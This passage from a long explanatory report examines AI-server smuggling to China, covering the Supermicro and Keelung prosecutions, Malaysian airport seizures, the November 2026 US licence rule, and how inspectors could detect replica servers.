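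EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn money by carrying other people's servers and have little reason to spend that much on their own, so the payments might have warned a bank while the trade was going on. A customs officer inspecting a crate in Los Angeles does not see who paid for it.

### Papers that looked valid at departure

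EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case, without naming the defendant, in which the goods had papers for Malaysia or Singapore. The papers appeared valid when the shipments left the United States because, prosecutors said, neither destination then required a licence. The description fits Lui, but also ALX Solutions, a company at the centre of a separate Los Angeles prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice says ALX made at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

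If an exporter sends servers to Kuala Lumpur and states that no licence is required, the statement is correct for the first flight considered alone. The export is illegal because the exporter knows that the servers will go on to China, but an officer who opened the crate would find only the servers listed on the invoice, addressed to a company that exists. In Operation Gatekeeper, by contrast, the smugglers had described accelerators as "adapter groups", so anyone who opened a box and recognised the contents could see that the papers were false.

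Officers in the transit country can see that servers are leaving for China or Hong Kong if the new papers give the true destination, but they can't see what the buyer promised the American seller. When Lui's servers allegedly passed through, Malaysia did not yet require its own permit for such exports, a rule it introduced in July 2025. A shipment could therefore break US law without giving a Malaysian officer an obvious reason to hold it.

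Investigators can put the two halves together later from bank transfers, messages and company records, but this takes time. The grand jury indicted Lui almost two years after the last payment Kovar reports from the Malaysian shipping companies.

Such prosecutions are also unusually vulnerable if a court excludes evidence because, as with the New Jersey chips, prosecutors have to prove what the defendant intended, often through messages or statements to investigators. EconoTimes reports that a court in one of the five American cases excluded key evidence, but does not identify the case, the court or the evidence, so it is unclear whether the ruling concerned the Tampa or Los Angeles prosecutions.

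### The November 2026 licence rule

The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 (RIN 0694-AK50) addresses shipments whose first destination needs no licence. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, or to transfer them between companies inside those countries. BIS says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add other countries.

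Exporters need no licence if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, provided they report the transaction. This lets American cloud companies keep equipping their data centres in Malaysia without applying for a licence for each shipment.

A separate part of the rule covers rented computing power, which a Chinese company can use over the internet from a Malaysian data centre without smuggling anything. Exporters now need a licence for any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, roughly that of 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If BIS can enforce this requirement, demand for smuggled chips may rise, because Chinese companies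 that can no longer rent accelerators abroad will have more reason to obtain their own.

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, a type of regulation that can take effect before the public has commented on it:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The licence requirements take effect |
| About 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
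| 19 January 2027 | The period for public comments closes |
| About 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies must have a licence to continue |

The main change for an officer at an American airport is that a missing licence now suggests a violation. If a crate of B300 servers is going to a Malaysian company with no American parent, the exporter should have a licence, which BIS can confirm before the flight leaves. BIS can also examine the buyer before the sale. If the rule had applied in 2024, someone in Lui's position would have had to name a Malaysian recipient for the 27 servers, and a licensing officer could have asked where its data centre was.

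Smugglers can respond by lying about the contents. A seller who once shipped correctly labelled servers to a false end user may now describe them as ordinary computers, which need no licence. An officer can discover that lie by opening the crate. The rule may therefore make physical inspection more useful than it was in cases like Lui's, but only if officers inspect enough crates or have a tip about the right one.

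### Responses and doubts

Singapore's government responded on the day of the announcement. Ang reports that it called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was discussing the details with US authorities and working with affected companies to understand the effect on their business. The statement, as reported, contains no promise to stop shipments that lack an American licence. Such a promise would have departed from the position the Ministry of Home Affairs had set out four days earlier.

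Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country would examine companies more closely, especially data centres, because it did not want to be a hub for shipments to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Three days before the rule, Malaysia had announced that its trade ministry and customs were checking whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country and, if so, whether lawfully.

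*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the rule partly to political pressure after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text of the rule, which BIS must now enforce.

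Critics have asked what the government expects the rule to achieve. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news outlet Bureaucracy Times, points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of destinations and does not establish how much of the diversion new licences would prevent, compared with better enforcement of the old rules. These are fair objections. The conduct alleged in all three prosecutions was already illegal, and the authorities failed to stop most of the goods because they did not know about it in time.

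The exception for American companies is another weakness, since Janford Realtor and EarthMade were both based in the United States. A smuggler could register a shell company in Florida, give it a Malaysian subsidiary and claim that the subsidiary needs no licence. The exporter's report would give BIS a name to investigate, but BIS would have to act on it before the servers moved on. Smugglers can also choose a transit country that is not on the list, and BIS can add that country only after it notices the change.

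Once the servers arrive, the United States still depends on the local authorities. The rule warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. These threats may persuade a government to inspect more shipments, but they do not give its police access to the suppliers' records. Singapore says it has been asking the United States for help with Supermicro's records since July 2025.

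## The Super Micro case and the replicas shown to inspectors

In Singapore's fraud cases, buyers are accused of deceiving Supermicro and other manufacturers, whereas prosecutors in Manhattan allege that one of Supermicro's founders helped a buyer deceive the company's compliance staff. Their indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, covers about $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than eight times the total in the Lui case. It also alleges that the smugglers set out thousands of replicas in warehouses so that inspectors would think the real servers were still there.

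The case has three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was a board member and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker who worked for the company as a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the accounts of what those two did are allegations. Supermicro and Nvidia are not defendants.

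### The route through Taiwan

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment, which alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the indictment, they told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a licence.

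The scheme began around October 2023 and involved servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have put a figure on the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, counting only those assembled in the United States. The true total is probably much higher, since Company-1 allegedly placed its orders at the defendants' direction. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion worth as smuggled, but the public documents don't say how many of the servers reached China.

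The prosecutors' summary also doesn't include the number of servers Company-1 bought. Lui allegedly paid about $280,000 a server in roughly the same period, and a newer B300 server costs at least $570,000 in the United States. At those prices, $510 million would buy between 900 and 1,800 servers, or roughly 40 to 90 a day over three weeks. If they weighed about as much as Supermicro's B300 model, they would fill two or three large freighter aircraft. The full $2.5 billion would buy between 4,400 and 8,900 servers, or about 35,000 to 71,000 accelerators at eight to a server.

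Jay Clayton, the US Attorney in Manhattan, credited investigators with stopping the scheme. His office does not mention recovering any of the servers.

### The holds and the August audit

Supermicro's compliance team, which checks that sales comply with export law, was suspicious of Company-1. As Company-1's orders grew, the team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, agreed with Company-1's executives how to manage the auditors' access, and helped to produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

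If the allegations are true, the holds failed because people who wanted the sales to go through had enough influence to get the servers released. A company can reduce this risk by giving its compliance staff sole power to lift a hold and by keeping sales managers out of audits of their own customers.

In August 2025 Supermicro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. The real servers had already gone to China, and non-working replicas stood in their place at a warehouse Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of these replicas in all. *The dummy server and the chip war*, from The Next Web, reports a further allegation that an auditor who was supposed to attend one inspection was instead enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1.

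The audit would have exposed the scheme if the warehouse had been empty or had held far fewer servers than the sales records showed. But an auditor who only counts servers and reads their labels cannot tell whether they contain accelerators.

The auditors might also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse. New accelerators lose value as faster ones come out, so a genuine cloud company wants to install them quickly. A delay can be innocent, because buildings and power connections are often finished late, and the false leases would have made that explanation more believable. An auditor could have tested it by visiting the data centre named in the lease, or by checking with the landlord and the electricity supplier.

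In an earlier internal inquiry in 2024, after EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and also found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The alleged smuggling was already under way, but a review of 11 transactions could easily miss it, particularly if the papers for each one named a plausible buyer.

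### How an end-use check works

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. For a pre-licence check, it may send someone to find out whether the proposed buyer is genuine before it decides on a licence application. For a post-shipment verification, it may visit after the goods arrive to see whether they are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as promised. BIS can make a post-shipment verification even when the export needed no licence.

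Export control officers posted to American embassies and consulates carry out many of these checks, and BIS also sends staff from the United States. An officer reviews a shipment's records, arranges a visit to the recipient and asks to see the goods. The officer then compares models, quantities and serial numbers with the records, and asks the staff what the equipment is for. If BIS cannot establish that a company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes further American exports to it harder.

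A visit abroad needs the company's consent and usually the host government's, so the company normally knows when the officer is coming and a smuggler has time to prepare.

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification of Company-1's purchases. Sun and another broker prepared for it at a warehouse, using some of the same dummies as in August. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked everything in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to AsiaOne's report on the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

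The U.S. Attorney's Office calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed Sun. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months later, so investigators may already have had doubts about Company-1 when the officer arrived. The camera footage is far better evidence of what was in the boxes than a count would have been.

### What would expose a replica

Counting boxes doesn't reveal whether any are replicas. Checking serial numbers helps if they are hard to remove from the machines, but these were on stickers that came off with warm air, and a smuggler can also print new ones. Weighing the boxes would catch replicas that are too light, but smugglers could add steel plates to make up the difference.

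An inspector who opens a server and looks for the accelerators should notice an empty case, but may not notice broken or obsolete chips under the right covers. To detect those, the inspector has to switch the server on. A working server reports its accelerators' serial numbers electronically, even if the stickers show different ones, and the inspector can run a short calculation on it to measure its speed.

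Inspectors can also verify the identity of recent Nvidia accelerators, each of which contains a secret key fixed during manufacture. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. A replica has no such key, and replaying an earlier signature fails because the number is different each time. The inspector must first disconnect the server from any network, or a dummy could pass the number to the real chip in Shenzhen and return its signature.

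These tests take longer than reading labels, but the inspector does not need to test every server. If a share *f* of the boxes in a large warehouse hold dummies and the inspector tests *n* boxes at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of boxes that hold dummies | Boxes to test for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 5 |
| One in five | 14 |
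| One in ten | 29 |
| One in a hundred | 299 |

The number of servers inspectors must test to find a dummy depends on the share that are dummies and hardly at all on how many servers the warehouse holds. If nearly all the real servers had gone to China, as prosecutors allege, testing one or two boxes would probably have been enough in either August or December. Inspectors would need to test far more if only a small share of a large stock had been stolen and replaced.

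The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses which boxes to test. A smuggler who keeps five working servers by the door can pass any number of inspections if the inspectors test only what they are shown. The inspector also needs a complete list of what the company bought and where each server is. Otherwise, the company can show the same real servers at one warehouse in the morning and at another in the afternoon.

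Even a perfect test shows only that the chips were there that day, so BIS would have to return or have the chips regularly report their location or identity. This would be a heavy burden for an agency with few officers abroad.

Both checks also came too late to stop the largest known shipments. The $510 million worth of servers had gone to China about three months before the August 2025 check and about seven months before the December one. An accurate result in August might have led Supermicro to refuse Company-1's next order, but it could not have recovered the servers already in China.

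### Chances to stop the servers on the way

An officer at an American airport would have seen Supermicro sending servers to its own facilities in Taiwan, shipments that normally needed no licence. As in the Lui case, the papers could be accurate, and opening a crate would have revealed nothing wrong. To justify a hold, the officer needed to know which customer had placed the order and where that customer meant to send the servers. Supermicro's sales records identified the customer, but prosecutors say the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives discussed delivery locations in China in encrypted messages.

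In Taiwan, Supermicro again had possession of the servers. This was probably the best place to stop them, because the compliance team had the goods, knew the buyer's name and had reason to be suspicious. It lacked reliable information about Company-1's data centres. The team could have got this without knowing anything about the brokers, by refusing to release more servers until someone outside the sales organisation had seen the earlier ones running.

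Once Company-1 had the servers, the local police could have searched the warehouse, but they would first have had to learn of a reason to. The workers who moved expensive new servers from Supermicro's boxes into plain ones were doing something few honest customers would ask for. In New Jersey, a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told agents about the pallets. Prosecutors have not reported a similar tip from anyone at Company-1 or the company that repacked its servers.

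The police would also have needed a local offence. In a country with laws like Singapore's, a fraud charge might have been possible. Some of Supermicro's managers allegedly knew the truth, but the compliance team did not, and the false papers helped persuade that team to release the goods. A defence lawyer would reply that the company knew what Liaw knew, and a court would have to decide whether his knowledge or the compliance team's belief counted.

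Customs officers at the last airport or port before China had the final chance to stop the servers. The unmarked boxes hid Supermicro's name from passing officers, but any officer who opened one would have found an AI server on its way to China, and BIS could have confirmed that Supermicro had no licence to send it there. Nothing in the public account suggests that an officer opened a box or that anyone asked BIS. Prosecutors have not named the country or described the export declarations, so it is impossible to say whether the officers were also shown false papers.

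The rule of November 2026 could have helped at one of these points. It does not cover Taiwan, so Supermicro could still have moved servers to its own facilities there without a licence. The next leg would have needed a licence if Company-1 was in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia and had no American parent. BIS could then have sent an officer to visit Company-1's data centre before Supermicro delivered anything. The smugglers would presumably have submitted the same false leases with the application, but an empty building is harder to disguise than a box. If Company-1 was in another Southeast Asian country, such as Vietnam, the rule would have made no difference.

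### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he had reached an agreement with prosecutors and that the court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027. The terms of the agreement are not public. Courts often delay a sentence until a cooperating defendant has testified, and Sun's date falls after Liaw's trial is due to begin, but neither side has said that Sun will testify.

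The plea makes it much harder to doubt that chips were smuggled and inspectors deceived, but it does not settle what Liaw knew. He was a senior vice-president in California, and to convict him prosecutors will have to connect him to what Company-1 and the brokers did in Asia. The messages and the record of who asked for the holds to be lifted will probably be more important evidence than the use of the hair dryer.

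Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, and the court released him on a $5 million bond. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the export-control charge alone. His trial was to begin on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. At a hearing on 10 June, his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, an order to hand over documents to a criminal investigation, and argued that the company's response could produce material for the defence. Rubenfeld (2026) reported that day in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the trial had been moved to March 2027.

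Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. He still had not appeared in court by 10 October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Supermicro describes itself as a victim of the three men. In August 2026 it said that a second board inquiry had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. It also said it had dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. The finding covers only current managers, and Liaw had resigned in March. Government inquiries continue. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the subpoena asks about the company's compliance programme and internal controls as well as Liaw's indictment, and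 that BIS, the Securities and Exchange Commission and foreign authorities have sent their own subpoenas or inquiries. In a separate investigation in July, authorities in Taiwan detained four Supermicro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company.

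## Taiwan's Keelung case, where 56 of 130 servers were stopped

The servers in the Manhattan case passed through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan with no sign that local officers took an interest. Officers did act in a separate case, which prosecutors in the northern port city of Keelung made public in May 2026. They say a group of traders and company insiders obtained 130 B300 servers by falsely claiming the machines would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four reached China, and the authorities stopped the other 56 before they left the island. Few chip cases have figures for both what got through and what was stopped. The press has reported no verdict, so the claims about the defendants' actions are allegations.

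### From the raids to the indictment

On 20 May, Keelung prosecutors sent a Coast Guard brigade to search 12 places, including the suspects' homes and offices. Investigators seized 50 servers, along with phones, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million (about $280,000). The next day a court approved the detention of three men, surnamed You, Wang and Chen. According to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, prosecutors accused them of buying dozens of servers in Taiwan and shipping them to Hong Kong by sea. Their export declarations allegedly gave a false name for the goods and a false destination in Northeast Asia.

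The sea route is unexpected, because flying a server costs little compared with the server's price. The smugglers may have thought customs officers paid less attention to shipping containers than to crates at an airport, but a slower route also gives investigators more time.

Investigators then turned to the companies that had supplied the servers or vouched for the buyer. On 29 June they searched another 12 places and questioned six people, according to TechNews 科技新報's *檢調擴大偵辦 AI 伺服器走私中港澳案，搜索青雲、是方與美超微台灣分公司* (2026). The searches included Supermicro's Taiwan branch, the distributor Albatron Technology, and Chief Telecom, which runs data centres. In July they detained a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, surnamed Chang (not the Steven Chang of the Manhattan case).

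Prosecutors indicted nine people on 24 August. Besides Chang, who worked with Nvidia's distributors, they charged two Supermicro sales managers, a distributor's chief executive, and people in customs clearance and data-centre services. Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro is a defendant.

The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* puts the illegal profit at more than NT$600 million (about $19 million), or roughly $250,000 for each server that reached China. This is broadly consistent with TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), which gives a resale price of about $1 million a server, close to double the American price. A smuggler who sells at double the purchase price breaks even after losing half of the servers, compared with four in five at the top asking prices Ferreira found.

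### Where the 130 servers went

The Associated Press gives the prosecutors' count for each route:

| Route | Servers | Accelerators, at eight a server |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 | 400 |
| Directly to China | 16 | 128 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 | 64 |
| Japan as declared destination, stopped in Taiwan | 56 | 448 |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 |

The group bought the servers in three transactions, of 2, 64 and 64, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The 50 servers sent through Indonesia and the 16 sent directly add up to 66, the total of the first two transactions. The eight that went through Japan and the 56 with Japan on their papers add up to 64, the size of the third. So the group probably got everything from its first two purchases into China, switched to Japan for the third, and lost 56 of those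 64 servers. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan, which helped to move the other eight.

The 50 servers that investigators seized in May are almost certainly part of the 56, because counting them separately would bring the total to 180 rather than 130. They are different from the 50 that went through Indonesia. No published account explains the other six. Investigators may have found them later, or customs may already have been holding them when the raids took place.

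The number of servers known to have escaped seizure changed much more. In May, prosecutors said "more than 10" had reached Hong Kong, so they appeared to have stopped most of the shipments. By August the figure was 74. Early reports of a seizure can easily overstate its success, because officers can count the seized servers immediately but have to reconstruct earlier shipments from account books and messages.

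### What led officers to the 56

Published accounts give two different origins for the case. TNW's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* credits customs with intercepting the 56 servers. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) adds, in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*, that customs officers had noticed an irregularity, but does not say what it was. The broadcaster 三立新聞網, however, traces the case to a drugs investigation.

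Both accounts could be true. Investigators following a drugs case might have come across the server traders and asked customs to look at their exports. The Coast Guard's role in the raids makes the drugs account more believable, since the Coast Guard investigates many kinds of smuggling, whereas Taiwan's economics ministry handles export licensing. The raids also suggest that an inquiry was already under way, because investigators must have known who the suspects were to search 12 places, including homes, in a day.

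It is also unclear where the servers were when they were seized. The May report says investigators seized 50 of them during the searches, while The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) says the authorities seized all 56 at the border. Customs may have blocked the export and left the servers in a warehouse, where investigators later collected them. No account mentions a tip about the shipment.

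If a customs officer found the mismatch unaided, by checking the papers or opening a crate, other customs services could copy the method. But if a drugs inquiry led officers to the traders, the stop depended on luck, and smugglers with no link to drugs would have got their servers out. The second explanation, or some mixture of the two, seems more likely, because the earlier 74 servers left Taiwan unstopped, 16 of them directly to China. The case is therefore good evidence that Taiwan can stop servers once investigators have identified the people moving them, but weak evidence that its routine checks work.

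A routine inspection could have worked here, though. Taiwan News reports that the suspects allegedly played down the technology by putting false information on their customs declarations. An officer who opened a crate and recognised an AI server would have known the declaration was false, even without knowing the server's real destination. In the Lui case, by contrast, the contents of the crates apparently matched the papers.

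### The charges and the missing export offence

Sending B300 servers to China without a licence breaks US law, but it was not a crime in Taiwan. The prosecutors relied on other laws and, The Korea Times reports, acknowledged that the export itself was not an offence. In the same statement, they referred to "illegal exports". News reports also use that phrase, which obscures the difference between US and Taiwanese law.

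Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In Taiwanese law, breach of trust means betraying the interests of someone whose affairs you manage, usually for gain. Under that charge, Nvidia and Supermicro are victims of their own employees.

The ninth defendant is charged in a related case, which concerns money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, not where the servers went. The Korea Times reports that three people were charged with embezzlement, so two of the other eight defendants presumably face that charge too. 三立新聞網 reports charges under Taiwan's securities law and describes false invoices used to take company assets.

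Prosecutors want up to five years in prison for seven defendants and lighter sentences for two who confessed and cooperated, according to The Korea Times. The Associated Press says prosecutors are seeking the five-year maximum for four. The two reports are compatible if they are seeking shorter terms for the other three of the seven.

Singapore's fraud charges against buyers work only if the supplier did not know the truth. A breach-of-trust charge avoids that problem because it punishes the supplier's managers for hiding the truth from their employer. But it would not work against a supplier whose owners had approved the smuggling, since nobody would have betrayed the company.

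Some of the confusion about Taiwan's law arises because Taiwan does have export controls with criminal penalties. The Ministry of Economic Affairs regulates "strategic high-tech commodities" under the Foreign Trade Act. In 臺灣高等法院's *刑事判決 112年度上訴字第702號*, a case under that act, the Taiwan High Court dismissed appeals by both the prosecutor and GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte. But the government had not put AI servers on the list of controlled goods. *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規* (曾, 2026) reported that when the first suspects appeared in court in May, Taiwan's trade administration reminded exporters that American rules applied to them extraterritorially. According to TNW, the European Union has a similar gap because its export list leaves out advanced accelerators.

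Taiwan has since begun to close the gap in its export controls. Officials were considering tighter controls by June, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). In October the government moved to add AI servers and the latest chips to the controlled list. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that smugglers will face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, once the change takes effect. Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, linked the change to commitments in a trade agreement Taiwan signed with the United States earlier in the year.

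*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) describes the ministry as still planning to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, a change that had not taken effect by early November. Another problem is that the United States and Taiwan restrict dealings with different companies. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wants Taiwan to examine the companies Washington listed before 2022, without automatically adopting every American designation.

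The new maximum sentence is no longer than the one prosecutors are already seeking. The change matters more for customs officers, who could hold a server because it lacked a permit, without first finding a forged document or a dishonest employee. Like the American rule of November 2026, the change would help less with servers shipped under a false name.

### What insiders do to a seller's checks

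Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary sold B300 servers only to companies on an approved list, and each buyer had to sign a promise not to resell them to customers in China. For orders of eight or more, staff from Supermicro and Nvidia also had to inspect the buyer's site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. (The Associated Press puts the threshold at more than eight.) Flying Tiger, a server-trading firm, got on the list and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. Albatron placed the order on its behalf, which spared Flying Tiger some of Supermicro's scrutiny.

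Prosecutors say the inspection was staged. Chang and one of the Supermicro managers allegedly took unsuspecting colleagues to a data centre and hid from them that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space for the servers. Chang then reported the inspection as complete. Prosecutors also call him the key figure in authorising the release of the B300 chips. Others in the group allegedly created fake websites and leases.

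The sellers therefore had an approved list, a signed promise, a site inspection and a release decision, but these safeguards were not independent. Two independent checks that each miss one bad order in ten will together miss only one in a hundred, but the second check adds nothing if the same dishonest manager can pass an order through both.

Honest colleagues can still be misled on a visit if the manager chooses the building and explains what they are looking at. They could have asked the data-centre operator to say who had leased the space. But prosecutors have also charged a Chief Telecom employee, so even a data-centre company's answer might have been false if it came from the wrong person.

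A building's power supply is harder to fake. Nvidia lists its own B300 server at 14.5 kilowatts, and at that rate 130 servers would draw about 1.9 megawatts, before cooling. An inspector could ask the power company whether the building had that much to spare. As in the Manhattan case, Supermicro could also have held back the last 64 servers until an outsider had seen the first 66 running.

Nvidia responded to the case by removing more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list, according to TNW. This leaves fewer possible shell companies to watch but also harms some honest buyers, and it does not deal with employees willing to vouch for a shell company. 何 notes that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had publicly criticised Supermicro's compliance programme, but prosecutors place someone who worked for Nvidia at the centre of this scheme. Supermicro says its cooperation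 with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

Insiders in customs clearance create a similar problem for governments. Exporters often leave their declarations to a customs broker, and officers who cannot open most crates have to trust what the broker files. A dishonest broker can make the invoice, packing list and declaration agree, so an officer who only compares documents will find nothing wrong.

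## Malaysia's seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

In 2026, Malaysian customs officers twice found AI servers shipped under false cargo descriptions in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. They seized 102 servers in total, nearly twice as many as Taiwan stopped in the Keelung case. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permit for sending advanced AI chips out of the country or through it. This gave the officers a simpler legal basis than investigators in Taiwan or Singapore, who had to rely on laws against breach of trust, forgery or fraud.

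### The June and October shipments

On the afternoon of 5 June, officers found 72 servers that smugglers had declared as computer components. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reports that the servers were being sent from one Asian country to another. They arrived by air, with Malaysia listed as a transit point, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

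Officers found another 30 on 15 October in a warehouse in the same zone. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the Malaysian press, says they had all travelled under one air waybill, the document that accompanies air cargo. They too had come from one unnamed Asian country and were bound for another.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
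| Customs valuation | RM52.92 million (about $13 million), with duties and taxes | RM49.5 million (about $12.1 million) |
| Average per server | About $180,000 | About $400,000 |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electric or electronic components, depending on the report |
| Announced | 26 June | 28 October |

On average, each October server was worth more than twice as much as each June server. Neither average matches the price of a new B300 server, which costs at least $570,000 in the United States. The June servers may have held older or fewer accelerators, or customs may have relied on an invoice that understated their price. Customs has not named the chips. If each server held eight accelerators, the two shipments contained 816.

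Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director by October, linked the second shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. Popular AI says the October case was the fifth of 2026, which would put all five within ten months. Officials have given no dates, quantities or places for the other three.

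AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports at least five cases involving seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October seizures alone add up to about RM102 million. Unless the total was much higher than RM100 million, the other three seizures were small, perhaps a few servers or some loose chips.

Officials have not explained what connects the cases either. The papers described the goods in nearly the same way, but unrelated smugglers could have chosen "components" independently because it is an obvious label for hiding a computer.

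### A law written for weapons of mass destruction

Malaysia's permit rule is based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls the export, transit and brokering of arms and of goods useful for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Malaysia had no comprehensive law of this kind in October 2003, when inspectors found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme in cargo from the ship BBC China.

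The discovery embarrassed Malaysia and strengthened the case for a worldwide rule. In a speech in February 2004, President George W. Bush described the Malaysian factory's role and urged the UN Security Council to make every state adopt export controls. The council did so that April in Resolution 1540, which also covers transit and transshipment. Malaysia still cites the resolution as a basis for its AI chip licence, according to *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), the World Trade Organization's record of a notification from the country.

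But Malaysia took six more years to pass its act. The bill went through the lower house in April 2010, shortly before President Barack Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington. The centrifuge parts probably helped bring about the law but were not enough on their own.

The act did not originally cover AI servers. In early March 2025, days after Singapore charged three men with fraud, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) was examining whether the alleged shipments from Singapore had broken Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *Govt to Determine Any Laws Breached in Alleged Shipment* (2025). Three months later, the ministry acknowledged that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods, Fortune (2025) reported.

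The ministry announced the permit rule on 14 July 2025, after reports that the United States planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). That week the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, said the government had found no evidence of AI chip smuggling. In remarks carried by Bernama, he suggested that demand from Malaysia's growing data-centre industry had raised suspicions. American prosecutors have since described shipments that went through Malaysia in 2024, so the government's failure to find smuggling was weak evidence that none had occurred.

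### What the permit rule requires

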